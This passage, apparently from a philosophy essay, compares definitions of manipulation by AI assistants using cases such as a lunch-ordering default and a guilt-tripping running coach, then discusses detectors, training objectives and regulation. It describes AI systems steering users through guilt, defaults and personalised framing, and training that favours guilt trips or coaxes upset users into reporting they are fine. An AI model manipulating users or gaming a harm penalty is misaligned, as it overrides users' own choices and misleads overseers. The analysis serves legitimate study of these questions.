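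Some honest messages fail a test of whether a message's effect depends on what people want. A fire alarm empties a building whatever people had planned for the afternoon. One could reply that they all wanted to survive, and that anyone who didn't might have stayed. But a guilt trip also depends on something the person wants, such as to keep her promises, so by the same reasoning it would pass the test. The result therefore depends on which wishes the researchers vary.

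The test also misses manipulation by a system that knows people very well. An assistant that takes lunch orders could work out what each customer would like and then use whichever trick gets her to order it. Every lunch would match the customer's wishes, although the assistant had made all the decisions. As personalisation improves, a growing number of manipulative systems will pass the test.

### The four test cases compared

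The table shows whether each test case counts as manipulation, assuming that all four exploit inertia or guilt and that the run benefits the user more than her distress harms her.

| Condition | Lunch default | Reversed default | Two equal dishes | Running coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mechanism only, graded by harm | Yes, mild | Yes, more serious | Yes, mild | Yes, mild |
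| Hidden influence required | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| Benefit to the system required | Depends on its reward | Depends on its reward | Depends on its reward | Depends on its reward |
| Exempt if the user agreed to the technique | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney's test | No | Yes | No | No |
| The user's wishes made no difference | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Depends on which wishes |

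Tarsney's test gives the same results as the harm condition in all four cases, even though Tarsney designed it partly to rule out paternalism by AI. A harm condition based on considered utility will usually match the test, because considered utility also depends on a person's own informed and reflective judgement. Under either one, an AI system may not impose someone else's idea of a good life on people, but it may manipulate them toward their own. Tarsney's parallel test for deception would count an exaggerated health warning as deceptive, because the warning leads people away from beliefs they would endorse. A silent default or a truthful guilt trip could pass both of Tarsney's tests.

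The running coach puts the most obvious pressure on its user, but it is the only case the covertness condition clearly excludes, because its message is in plain view.

Every entry in the agreement row is "yes" because the lunch customer only asked for a suggestion and the runner only made a plan. If the customer had accepted terms of service that let the app preselect dishes and rely on her not changing them, the exemption would also cover the reversed default, even though it gives her the worse lunch. An exemption for consent can therefore permit some harmful influence that a harm condition would catch.

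The row for benefit says nothing about the user. Two assistants could send identical messages with identical effects, and only one would be manipulative, because its developers had rewarded it differently. (If a benefit to the restaurant also counts, the two equal dishes become a definite "yes".)

In the last row, "mostly" means that customers with mild preferences keep whatever is in the cart, while a vegetarian would still remove a burger. The app wouldn't have sent the runner the message if she had never planned to run, so her wishes in autumn made a difference. Her wishes today may not, because guilt could get her out of the door even if she would now rather swim.

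### Whether manipulation can be defined at all

Perhaps manipulation has no precise definition. People's long-term goals are often unsettled, and they work them out partly by talking to others. If a woman's friend talks her into leaving banking for nursing, the friend has changed her goals. Whether she calls this good advice or manipulation will probably depend on whether she is happy with the change. Everything she wants has earlier causes, including things other people told her, yet people tend to think a choice is really hers only if it began with her and not with whoever was influencing her.

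This becomes a practical problem when a system can predict people well. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the customer will choose the bowl if it mentions health first, and the burger if it mentions taste first. Both points are true and relevant, and it has to start with one of them, so the order it picks in effect decides her lunch. It could ignore its prediction, but a system that never considered how people would react to its words would explain things badly. A good maths tutor notices what confuses a student and changes the explanation.

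These are good reasons to doubt that any formula will settle every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995, much as Cohen did later, that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. But this doesn't support keeping the harm condition, because a definition that includes it still needs a mechanism condition and is just as vague about which means are manipulative. At best, the vagueness matters in fewer cases.

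Gibert, in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), offers a way to answer the moral questions without defining manipulation. The basketball example is hers, as is one about a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for a sweater. Gibert thinks both women make someone's reasoning worse without doing anything wrong. In her view, whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether it infringes some other right, so we can ask directly whether the lunch default infringes any of the customer's rights.

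Parmer doubts that this makes the problem any easier, because debates about rights are just as hard to settle. People might also have a right not to be manipulated, and we would need to know what manipulation is to find out whether they do. Parmer illustrates the difficulty with another case from Gibert's paper, in which Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert explains why this is wrong by appealing to a right not to be misled. Parmer considers that explanation ad hoc without a general theory of such rights.

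The objection seems correct for cases like Molly's, where it is hard to name the right without describing the manipulation. But Gibert's approach works well when the right is obvious. For example, we don't need a definition of manipulation to know that patients have a right to decide about their own operations.

### What the definition is for

A detector that looks for manipulation in conversations can examine what a chatbot wrote, but it usually can't determine whether the user was better off a month later, so a harm condition would require guesswork. The detector's definition of manipulation also shouldn't require intent, since *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) warns that unintended manipulation by AI may be a much greater threat than people who deliberately use AI to manipulate. A mechanism condition suits a detector best, and reviewers can use estimated harm to decide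 which conversations to read first. But the condition can't be too broad. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 conversations contain manipulation worth worrying about, and the detector flags those along with 2,000 jokes, stories and pep talks. Only one flag in 41 would matter, and reviewers would soon stop reading carefully.

A **training objective** has to hold up under training that favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the running coach gets 5 points per run. An honest question gets users to run 60% of the time and earns 3 points on average, while a guilt trip works 90% of the time and earns 4.5. If the developer penalises only harmful manipulation, and the guilt trip looks harmless, training will favour the guilt trip. A penalty of more than 1.5 points on every guilt trip, harmful or not, would make training favour the question. A penalty for harm also rewards making harm look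 smaller, for example by getting upset users to report that they are fine.

Penalising a mechanism can also fail, because the system may learn kinds of pressure that nobody thought to penalise. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences might discourage manipulative language, but only if the people giving feedback aren't manipulated themselves. They propose using evaluators other than the people talking to the system. Those evaluators would also need examples of acceptable influence, because otherwise they might train an AI coach not to encourage people.

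A ban needs some threshold, because people must be able to know in advance what they can be punished for. The AI Act uses significant harm as its threshold, but a law could instead list specific techniques or require consent. Tarsney argues for holding AI to stricter standards than people. We tolerate mild deception from advertisers and politicians partly because we expect it and can allow for it, and because people are roughly equal in their ability to mislead each other. An AI system could tailor its messages to millions of people and may eventually persuade them far better than any human. This is a reason to regulate some manipulation before anyone can show significant harm, perhaps by requiring the company to disclose or change the technique, and to keep large fines for cases that hurt people.

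A moral theory has to explain people's complaints, even though it doesn't have to detect or punish anything. The patient whose surgeon tricked her into a successful operation has a good complaint even though she benefited, while the basketball player who fell for a taunt has a weak one even though he lost the game. A definition with a harm condition would count the taunt as manipulation but not the surgeon's trick.
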